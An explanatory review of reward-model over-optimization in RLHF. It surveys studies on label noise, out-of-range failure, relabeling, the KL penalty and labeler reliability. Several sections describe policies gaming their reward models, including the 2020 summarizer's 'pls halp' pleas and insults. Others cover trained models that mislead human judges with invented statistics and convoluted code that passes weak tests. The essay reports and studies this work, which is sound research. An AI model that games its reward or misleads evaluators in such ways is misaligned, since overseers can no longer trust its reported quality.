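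Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how much label noise alone explains. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each in turn served as the gold reward model, with the other nine as imperfect copies. They then optimized policies against the copies, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty.

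If noise were the only problem, a reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers would determine how much of the gain is real. Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically, but their equations reduce to a short formula:

share of the gain that is real = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

An accuracy of 75% gives 50%, 70% gives 35%, and 90% gives 90%. The best-of-N results included outliers that this relationship cannot explain. With one of the ten models as gold, true quality hardly fell as selection became stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every copy, even though some were about as accurate as the copies in the first case. Accuracy still helped predict how well the policies turned out, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

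### Failure outside the training range

For ratings to fall below their starting point, the reward model's errors must grow as the summaries get worse. Extremal Goodhart, another of the four categories, is a natural source of such errors. The reward model learns a pattern that holds in its training data, and optimization then leads the policy to produce summaries for which the pattern no longer holds.

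As an invented example, let d measure how urgently a summary pleads for help, and suppose its true effect on quality is d − d²/8. In the training data d runs only from 0 to 1, where this curve is nearly straight. A reward model that learns the line 0.875·d is off by at most about 0.03 points there, which shifts a predicted preference by less than one percentage point, so no realistic number of labels would expose the error. At d = 4 the reward model predicts a gain of 3.5 points when the true gain is 2, the maximum possible. At d = 8 it predicts 7, while the true gain is zero. Beyond that point the summaries are worse than ones that make no plea, but their predicted scores keep rising.

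The 2020 curve has the same shape. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to cause most of the falls in their own simulations, which used a gold reward model in place of labelers, but they did not test it separately. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers are always better may learn to score longer answers higher without limit.

The two remaining categories are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart involves a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but adding words doesn't make an answer informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to act much like noise. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model, and they considered the models in their experiments too weak to do that.

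There is good circumstantial evidence that rm3 failed outside its training range. Its training data stopped at 3.2 nats, and the 250-nat policy exaggerated a few ordinary features of Reddit summaries, such as a closing request for advice, to an absurd degree. But nobody has tested this directly, for example by having labelers score that policy's summaries one feature at a time.

### Fresh labels on optimized summaries

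If a reward model fails on text it wasn't trained on, the obvious remedy is to have people judge that text and then retrain the model. The team did this between rm3 and the final models. Labelers made 4,256 comparisons between pairs of summaries from the 9.4-nat policy and 4,037 between pairs from the 19.0-nat policy.

Most of these labels compare two summaries from the same policy. Reward models learn only from score differences, so a pair of summaries that share a fault gives the reward model no reason to penalize it. Same-policy pairs can therefore expose a fault that appears in some of the policy's summaries, but not one that appears in all of them. That takes a comparison with another source, and there are 1,288 of those for the two policies together: 423 with references, 434 with best-of-N summaries and 431 with a larger supervised model's summaries. This may have been enough, since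 a fault that appears in every summary from a policy is easy to learn.

The paper cannot show how much the new labels moved the peak, because it has no curve for the final reward models. Even with that curve, the effect of the labels would be hard to isolate, because the team also improved the training settings and cleaned the data between generations.

The 19.0-nat policy and the final policy of the same size ended at almost the same distance from the same baseline, so they can be partly compared. A reader could recount the first policy's score from the released labels and compare it with the final policy's 61%. A large gap would suggest that the later reward model tracked the labelers better at that distance, but it would not show where human ratings peaked for either reward model.

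*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a more formal account of over-optimization, as a mismatch between the model that wrote the training summaries and the current policy. After the first policy update, the usual procedure no longer estimates the right reward model for the text the policy now writes. Even unlimited comparisons of the original model's output might not lead to the best policy. The paper proposes refitting the reward model for the current policy without new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the current policy's responses at every training step.

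Gao and colleagues predicted how much repeated relabeling should help. In their simulations, PPO improved true quality by approximately d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. If developers instead cover the same distance in k rounds, training a new reward model for each, the gain increases by b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. Four rounds would add 1.39·b·d.

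The term with a, which Gao and colleagues link to noise, does not change. Each new reward model is still noisy, so retraining should do little to reduce the early shortfall but should reduce the later fall considerably. Taken literally, the formula also implies that k rounds multiply the highest achievable gain by k, though Gao and colleagues warn that it must stop holding at some number of rounds.

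*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining of the reward model and the policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, replaced the human labelers. The policies had about 410 million parameters, and most of the other reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose between its answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

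Retraining the reward model and restarting the policy kept true scores positive past about 200 nats, where the first-round policies' scores collapsed to below zero. The answers were longer than the 2020 summaries, so the distances are not comparable. Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Training it on only the newest 1,000 instructions worked less well but still prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, which is good evidence that where the labels come from matters as well as how many there are.

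The gains became small after about three rounds instead of continuing to multiply as the simple formula implies, and some over-optimization remained in the fourth. Retraining extended the range in which the reward model could be trusted, but in every round the distribution of its scores moved away from the gold model's again once the policy had gone beyond the text in the latest training data.

The starting point for each round's policy also mattered, and restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's result often inherited its over-optimization, and by the third and fourth rounds their average true score no longer rose above zero. Stiennon and colleagues had used the safer method on both counts in 2020.

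### More labels and larger reward models

The other remedy is a generally better reward model. The 2020 experiments trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. From these, they estimated that accuracy rises by about 1.1 percentage points when the data doubles and about 1.8 when the model size doubles.

At those rates, gaining five points would take either about 23 times as much data (roughly 1.5 million comparisons) or a model seven times as large. The increase from rm3's data to the final dataset accounted for only about half a point. If the final reward model really was much harder to exploit, the main reason must be which summaries the labelers compared.

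The larger final model was already nearly as accurate as a single labeler, which limited what this measure could show. The accuracy gains also don't establish what happens under heavy optimization. Gao and colleagues found in their simulations that larger reward models declined more slowly as optimization went on. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whether the loss was reduced with more data or more parameters. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models of similar accuracy led to very different declines. The two teams used different measures and made reward models worse in different ways, so neither result rules out the other.

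Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model on new comparisons helps more than repeating the same ones. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Training the reward model for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the policy, while one pass over 8,000 helped considerably.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

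The KL penalty keeps a policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. In their simulations, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner but didn't improve quality at any given distance. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. If it also holds for human labelers, the coefficients in the 2020 experiment only set how far each policy moved along a single curve of quality against distance.

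Kwa and colleagues worked out when a penalty can succeed in principle. The ideal penalized policy weights each summary by e^(r/β). If the score r is quality plus an independent error, this weight equals e^(quality/β) times e^(error/β). The second factor doesn't affect quality, so the policy favors good summaries as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model, and a lighter penalty always gives better summaries. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case quality can rise without limit, provided that enormous errors are rare enough.

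A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose that chance is 1/x³. Then one summary in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises the share of such summaries to one in a thousand increases its average score by more than 1 point, while its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.013 nats. A policy can get a similar increase by raising the share of summaries that score above a million to one in a million, with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. The penalty on both policies is tiny, and a reader would not notice any improvement over the original model from either.

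If scores are normally distributed, a policy would have to move about 5 nats to raise its average by one standard deviation using only summaries that score ten standard deviations above the mean. That is ten times as far as it would have to move if it shifted all of its scores upward together.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 30,000 random token sequences and for 16,000 texts from a chat model mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy, while its average reward would rise by only 0.02 or 0.03 points.

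Light tails and independent errors together should rule out any fall in quality, yet quality fell in the OpenAI experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, because people often dislike the features that earn undeserved reward. The insults and misspellings in the 2020 samples fit that explanation. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones. Rm3's scores for a large sample of baseline summaries would help settle the question, but nobody has published them.

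Later experiments suggest that developers need the penalty less when the reward is more reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a KL penalty with other restraints on policies of three sizes, with a model judging the results. The penalty worked reasonably well, but limiting the size of the training gradients worked better, especially with less accurate reward models. Some recent large-scale training has dropped the penalty, mostly where a rule can check whether an answer is correct.

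*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. When the reward model was fine-tuned to give cautious scores to unfamiliar responses, policies did better without the penalty.

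## Can the labelers' ratings be taken as quality?

Fresh labels, larger reward models and the KL penalty are all meant to keep the reward model close to the labelers' choices, but none of them helps if the labelers approve of bad summaries. The 2020 curve shows how often labelers preferred a summary to the reference, so a fault they liked would appear as an improvement. The 2019 labelers, for example, favored copied sentences. How far to trust the 2020 labelers depends partly on how often they agreed with the researchers and partly on errors that would not show up as disagreement.

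### How often labelers and researchers agreed

Both teams measured how often two people judging the same summaries made the same choice. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of the questions to five labelers each, and later had two of the paper's authors answer each of 100 questions from that set. Stiennon and colleagues compared their labelers' choices with their own throughout the project, and their main agreement figures are for pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised baseline.

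The raw percentages are not comparable, because the 2019 labelers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labelers between two. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The usual correction is

corrected agreement = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement that guessing would produce. A value of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the two always agree.

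| Who judged | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% (±5) | 0.17 | 77% (±2) | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% (±5) | 0.48 | 73% (±4) | 0.46 |
| Two labelers | 46% (±2) | 0.28 | 69% (±2) | 0.37 |

The researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both studies, so the task had probably not become much easier for a careful judge. But corrected agreement between researchers and labelers tripled.

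The main text of the 2019 paper reports 46% agreement between authors and labelers on Reddit summaries, and 38% on continuing stories in a positive tone. An appendix gives those same numbers for pairs of labelers, but 38% on summaries and 44% on stories for an author and a labeler, so the main text probably repeats the wrong row. Even at 46%, agreement corrected for chance would be 0.28, about half the 2020 level. The 2020 figures are also slightly high, since the team left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent.

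A labeler can disagree with a researcher out of carelessness or because the labeler has a different idea of a good summary. If labelers share the researchers' standard but apply it less carefully, they should agree with a researcher at least as often as with each other. For the 2019 story continuations, labelers agreed with a researcher 44% of the time and with each other 38% of the time. For the Reddit summaries, they agreed with a researcher 38% of the time and with each other 46% of the time, as one would expect if they had a standard of their own. This 8-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is only weak evidence. The questions used summaries from the starting model, which rarely copied, so a preference for copying can't have contributed much to the gap.

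In 2020 the labelers agreed with researchers more often than with each other, which suggests that their disagreements came from carelessness or the difficulty of the task. Stiennon and colleagues also found that, on comparisons judged by several labelers, the majority choice of three matched a researcher 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. That is close to the roughly 78% expected if the labelers made independent mistakes and the researchers made mistakes about as often. If the labelers had shared a taste that the researchers lacked, extra votes would have reinforced it instead of canceling it.

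Independent mistakes by labelers flatten the curve, but they cannot move its peak or turn a rise into a fall. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time when comparing the paper's main policies with the reference summaries, the same kind of comparison used for the curve. If all comparisons were equally hard, this would mean that each labeler picked the more popular summary about 84% of the time. A policy whose summaries were the more popular ones in 70% of comparisons would then score 64%, and one at 30% would score 36%.

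### What the 2020 team did differently

Ziegler and colleagues ended their paper by blaming poor data quality, which online collection had made worse, and planned to collect labels in batches instead. Batch collection removes the half-hour deadline for returning labels and lets researchers check them before any model trains on them. The 2020 team adopted this plan and also took over much of the work of managing the labelers.

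The 2020 researchers recruited labelers from the freelancing site Upwork and from two labeling companies, Lionbridge and Scale. Scale had also supplied the 2019 labelers, so a change of supplier is not the whole explanation. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with them. After that, each labeler spent 10–20% of the time on comparisons that others also judged, so the researchers could spot outliers and show labelers where they had disagreed. Labelers could discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. They dismissed the weakest labelers and kept good ones for the whole project.

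Labelers were paid by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they completed. This removed the most obvious reason to take shortcuts such as checking only for copied sentences, although a speed requirement still put some pressure on them. Labelers also had to write down what a summary seemed to mean before reading the post, which made copying a less useful cue because they could not yet tell whether a sentence was copied.

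The labelers' standards could still have shifted over the months as they got used to the newer policies. To check for this, the team included comparisons between the supervised baseline and the reference summaries in most batches and tracked how often labelers preferred each. These rates stayed constant within noise, which is good evidence that the labelers judged ordinary summaries the same way throughout. It is weaker evidence about optimized summaries, because labelers could have learned to tolerate a new phrase that appeared in neither the baseline nor the reference summaries.

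Stiennon and colleagues made all these changes together, and their procedures became stricter as the project went on, so nobody can say which change mattered most. The training set took thousands of labeler hours and a lot of the researchers' time. Afterwards they tried cleaning the data further by dropping low-confidence choices, or all the choices of labelers who agreed less with the researchers. This generally made the reward models worse, so even the weaker labels were apparently useful.

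### Flaws that labelers like

Even with careful management, the experiment has a design problem, because the same pool of people supplied both the choices that trained the reward model and the ratings that tested the policies. A summary's reward can differ from its real quality because the reward model misjudges what labelers want or because labelers want the wrong thing. The curve compares the reward model's predictions with the labelers' preferences, so it can reveal only the first kind of error. If a policy learns a trick that labelers like, the predicted and actual preferences rise together and the plot looks like a success.

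Ziegler and colleagues warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate their own models with the labelers who had trained them, because training gives a model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process. They printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves. The labelers' ratings alone would have made the 2019 models look clearly better than human writers.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues described the mismatch between the labels people give and what they intend as a second source of over-optimization, but explicitly left it out of their set-up. In their simulations, the gold model both supplies the labels and defines true quality, so the labels cannot differ from true quality.

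The 2020 paper includes an example of labelers choosing an inaccurate summary. A woman planning her wedding writes that she dreads trying on dresses with her future mother-in-law, because her own mother left when she was 14 and she may end up in tears. One summary describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. The other mentions only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. The researchers picked this case from ten that divided labelers, so it isn't typical. The choice also didn't break the rules, because the instructions ranked the essence of a post above accuracy. But a reward model trained on such choices learns that a summary with a small invention can score higher than an accurate one that covers less.

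The labelers' agreement with the researchers cannot rule out faults that both groups overlook. Stiennon and colleagues trained the labelers to share their own judgment of what makes a good summary, so they may also have passed on their blind spots. The labelers also rated summaries on a first reading, which misses a good deal. The researchers' agreement with one another rose to about 95% after they discussed the summaries, so a second look could evidently settle most of their disagreements.

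### Confident text and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what an overall rating leaves out. They collected a total of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

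The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. Refusing the task lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less. Misrepresenting the source is the central failure for a summarizer, but a reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize it only weakly.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either in an authoritative, persuasive tone or in a cautious, uncertain one. They hid this instruction from the crowdworkers and themselves checked 300 texts for each kind of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and misrepresentations than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Assertiveness and overall quality scores were correlated at 0.68 across texts, but this does not establish which causes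 which.

The crowdworkers were paying attention, since more than 97% of the time they marked down texts that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong request. They also agreed with one another reasonably well, even about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect). But attentive raters can agree and still miss the same errors.

The study has weaker evidence on how training responds to this bias. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality, but the models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the finding preliminary. They also judged the true error rate by their own reading, which they admit isn't strictly unbiased. Their raters were crowdworkers who hadn't received the months of feedback that OpenAI's labelers did. They suggest trained and properly paid annotators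 as a partial remedy, and OpenAI's 2020 labelers fit that description fairly well.

### A test with known answers

A summary of a Reddit post cannot be checked against a known correct answer, so a study of summaries cannot easily distinguish higher approval from higher quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks where correctness can be checked. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a contest-style problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

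The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and a general one fitted to 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They had too little human data to fit a reward model for programs. In a pilot study, people wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so the team rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests.

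They then asked people to judge the models' output from before and after this training, without telling them which model had produced it. For the questions, 35 native English speakers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per problem and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Each figure is based on 250 questions or problems.

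| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

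The table also shows which answers received the extra approvals. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If correctness did not change, the rise in approvals of wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the rises in the two rates. For programs that is 14.35 points, so in effect all of the extra approvals went to programs that did not work. For questions with the task-specific reward model it is 10.8 points, and approvals of right answers fell by 4.8 points.

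Carelessness does not explain this, since the judges took slightly longer over the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Their comments suggest why the trained models' answers convinced them. One answer cited invented statistics, and the judge wrote that the figures showed it was correct. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test the judge had thought of, and they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote before this training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but a different judge could easily find its error.

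As a control, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead and had people judge 160 of the same items. Correctness rose, and the judges approved of wrong answers much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to be responsible for the higher approval of wrong answers.

### The dispute over that test

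Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect came from faults in the training set-up. They reran the code for the question task and found that the trained policy picked the same letter about 98% of the time. The code had cut each passage to 482 tokens before the policy saw it. They had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the cut versions. Because the reward models also never saw any of the passage, the policy could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

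They then fixed the set-up for the general reward model by giving the policy and the reward model the whole passage, switching to a newer language model that could read passages of that length, and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near chance. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So the original pattern also depended on the older model or the prompting, and they did not test these two separately.

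Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain models for the task-specific reward model or for the programming task. In the programming task they found a milder version of the same fault. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have pushed the policy toward dense code. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much of it this experiment measured.

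*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They say that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but grant that intention is a matter of degree.

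Their second point is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which presents the training as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not mention the missing passage. But the critique does not invalidate the finding that judges who had the passage approved more wrong answers after training than before, whatever made the policy write such arguments. The experiment shows that optimization can raise approval without raising quality when neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts. It provides little evidence about how often that happens when they can.

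The 2020 summarizers were in a better position because Stiennon and colleagues had removed posts longer than 512 tokens, so the policy and the reward model could both take in the whole post. The labelers also had a fair chance to read it all, since a post of that length takes a minute or two. The judges of those arguments had three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read.

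### The fall and the rise

The fall in the 2020 curve is easier to believe than the rise. It could be an illusion only if labelers had marked down good summaries, and the printed samples from the most extreme policy, which include insults and pleas to "pls halp", are clearly bad. Labelers rejected the summaries that the reward model rated most highly, even though they had no reason to expect such text and, as far as the published instructions show, their training did not mention it. They also had defensible reasons for judgments that surprised the researchers, such as preferring the opening sentences of news articles to the highlights.

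The rising part, and the position of the peak, depend more on the labelers having no shared bias. Write the labelers' average rating at optimization strength d as

L(d) = Q(d) + B(d)

where Q is real quality and B is the extra credit that labelers give for things that don't make a summary better. L peaks where its slope is zero, which is where the slope of Q equals minus the slope of B. If B is still growing there, Q is already falling. With invented numbers, let Q = 2d − d² and B = d/2. Quality peaks at d = 1, but the ratings go on rising until d = 1.25, by which point quality has dropped 6% below its best.

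Length is the most likely source of such credit in the 2020 data, since labelers leaned toward longer summaries and the policies' summaries grew longer. Small made-up details that improve coverage are another. If labelers instead disliked harmless oddities of phrasing, B would shrink with optimization and the ratings would peak before quality did.

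## Has the human-rated curve been measured again since 2020?

The 2020 curve came from one group of about 80 contractors judging one kind of text, so the position of its peak may partly reflect their preferences. Ratings from other people on another task would show how general the pattern is, and at least one later team collected such ratings and found the same rise and fall. Most other teams have used models in place of human raters, which is much cheaper but leaves open whether people would agree with the results.

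### Ratings by people

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chat assistants with 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. They saved snapshots of the policy during four training runs and had crowdworkers compare the snapshots' answers for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues reported the results as Elo scores, the rating scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A reward-model lead of s points means odds of e^s to 1, so it should correspond to 400·s/ln 10, or about 174·s, Elo points. The crowdworkers' ratings did not match these predictions, but they improved significantly during training, and the paper reports no fall. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to distributional shift, a difference between the data a reward model learned from and the data it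 later has to score.

Weak optimization probably doesn't explain this. The team's KL coefficient was 0.001, a fiftieth of the value in OpenAI's main 2020 runs, and the policies typically stayed within 100 nats of their starting point, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points. However, the reward model was 40 times the size of rm3, and chat answers are usually longer than 48 tokens, so the same total distance means less change per token. The team also kept adding labels on recent policies' answers. To test the value of those labels, they trained two policies, each on about 44,000 comparisons. One used only early data, and the other used an even mix of early data, best-of-N answers and answers from recent policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix.

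The team ran into over-optimization earlier in the project but published no human-rated curve of it. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Like the "pls halp" template of 2020, this was a reasonable tendency that training had pushed much too far.

Because human ratings were slow and expensive to collect, Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper check. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized policies against one and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimization gave higher scores. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one. The researchers note that the check cannot detect a mistake that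 both reward models share.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, came closer to repeating the 2020 experiment. Their models had to follow short instructions, such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression". They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. Crowdworkers compared pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the team trained a reward model on these comparisons. They then optimized against the reward model with PPO, with best-of-N, and with expert iteration, which trains a model to imitate the answers that best-of-N selects.

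The researchers gave 34 crowdworkers a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time, although the paper's discussion of limitations mentions only 13. For 805 new instructions, these workers compared each policy's answers with those from Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

As the team trained longer with PPO or raised N in best-of-N, the win rate rose with the average reward up to a point and then fell. The best PPO policy won 55.1% of comparisons and the starting model won 44.3%, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. The main text doesn't give the size of the fall, but it does give best-of-N win rates of 51% at N = 16 and 50.7% at N = 1024. The larger N moves the selected answers about 4 nats further from the starting model (using the formula log N − (N−1)/N), but people liked them no better.

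Different people, rating a different task with a different starting model, also preferred moderately optimized policies to heavily optimized ones. This is the best evidence that the 2020 fall was not specific to OpenAI's labelers or to Reddit. It shares one weakness with the earlier work, since the same pool of workers supplied the training labels and the final ratings. These workers also preferred longer answers, and the average answer grew from 278 characters for the starting model to 570 for best-of-16, so part of the rise in ratings may again be due to length.

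*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports human ratings for three rounds of training on helpfulness and harmlessness. People and GPT-4 rated the models from later rounds higher. But the team collected new preference data for each round, so the result does not show what happens when a policy keeps optimizing against one fixed reward model.

### When simulated raters disagree with people

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the crowdworkers. They built a pool of 13 simulated labelers by giving several models different prompts, and reversed a quarter of the pool's choices at random when producing training labels. When this pool did the labeling and judging, the win rate rose and then fell, as it had with the crowdworkers. When a single GPT-4 prompt did both, the win rate did not fall within the range they tested, even though that prompt agreed with human majorities at least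 as often as the pool did.

The researchers suspect that people's inconsistency weakens the reward model and so causes some of the over-optimization. On their measure of variability, the crowdworkers scored 0.35, the training pool 0.43 and the single prompt 0.1. But Gao and colleagues found falls even with labels that contained no random noise, so noise isn't necessary for a fall. Noisier labels may make the curve peak earlier, in which case the GPT-4 curve ended before its peak.

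A second comparison is more worrying for anyone who relies on simulated judges. The simulated judges gave the starting model a win rate of 36.7% and the best PPO policy trained on simulated labels a win rate of 46.8%. When crowdworkers rated the best policy from that training recipe, it won 43% of comparisons, while the starting model won 44%. The simulated judges had also supplied that policy's training labels, so this is the same problem that Ziegler and colleagues described in 2019, with models as the labelers.

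### A reward model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters entirely, citing cost. Fitting a curve requires measuring small differences at many points, and each measurement needs many labels.

In AlpacaFarm, having crowdworkers rate one model on 805 instructions cost $242, or about 30 cents per comparison. At that price, the 2,500 comparisons needed to get the standard error of a win rate down to one percentage point would cost about $750. A curve with ten policies would cost about $7,500, and a dozen curves for different reward models about $90,000. These estimates leave out the training and supervision that OpenAI gave its 2020 labelers. Cost is a good reason not to use people to study how the curve changes with the size of the reward model, but a weaker reason not to measure a single curve again.

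Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project on following written instructions, as their gold model. It scored pairs of answers from the starting policy, and the higher-scoring answer was always labeled as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which gave every answer an exact "true" score at almost no cost.

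One of their printed examples shows a strength and a weakness of the method. The question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a muddled answer about a tornado highest. The proxy scored that answer above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it below (−0.34 against 0.48). Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, slightly above the sponge, although most people would call the sponge the correct answer.

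The gold model is thus an imperfect stand-in for people. It also belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to human labelers because reward models' errors are correlated. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate a text, the simulation won't detect the error.

### Where the fitted curves peak

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their reinforcement learning results uses d, the square root of the KL divergence, as does its counterpart for best-of-N. A small change to a policy changes the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Reward should therefore grow linearly with d at first, as Bai and colleagues had observed in their own training runs.

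If R is the gain in the average gold score over the starting policy, the formulas are

best-of-N: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d.

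Each formula always has the same shape when measured relative to its own peak. If s is d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a fraction of its maximum is 2s − s² for best-of-N and s·(1 − log s) for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-N: share of maximum gain | Reinforcement learning: share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
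| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Best-of-N therefore loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at e², or 7.4, times.

The position of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and lowering b to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats. Gao and colleagues found that b shrinks smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger, while a hardly changes. Something similar may happen when a reward model improves through better labels, although they found the trends with data less regular. If so, even a modest improvement between rm3 and the final 2020 reward models could have moved the peak a long way.

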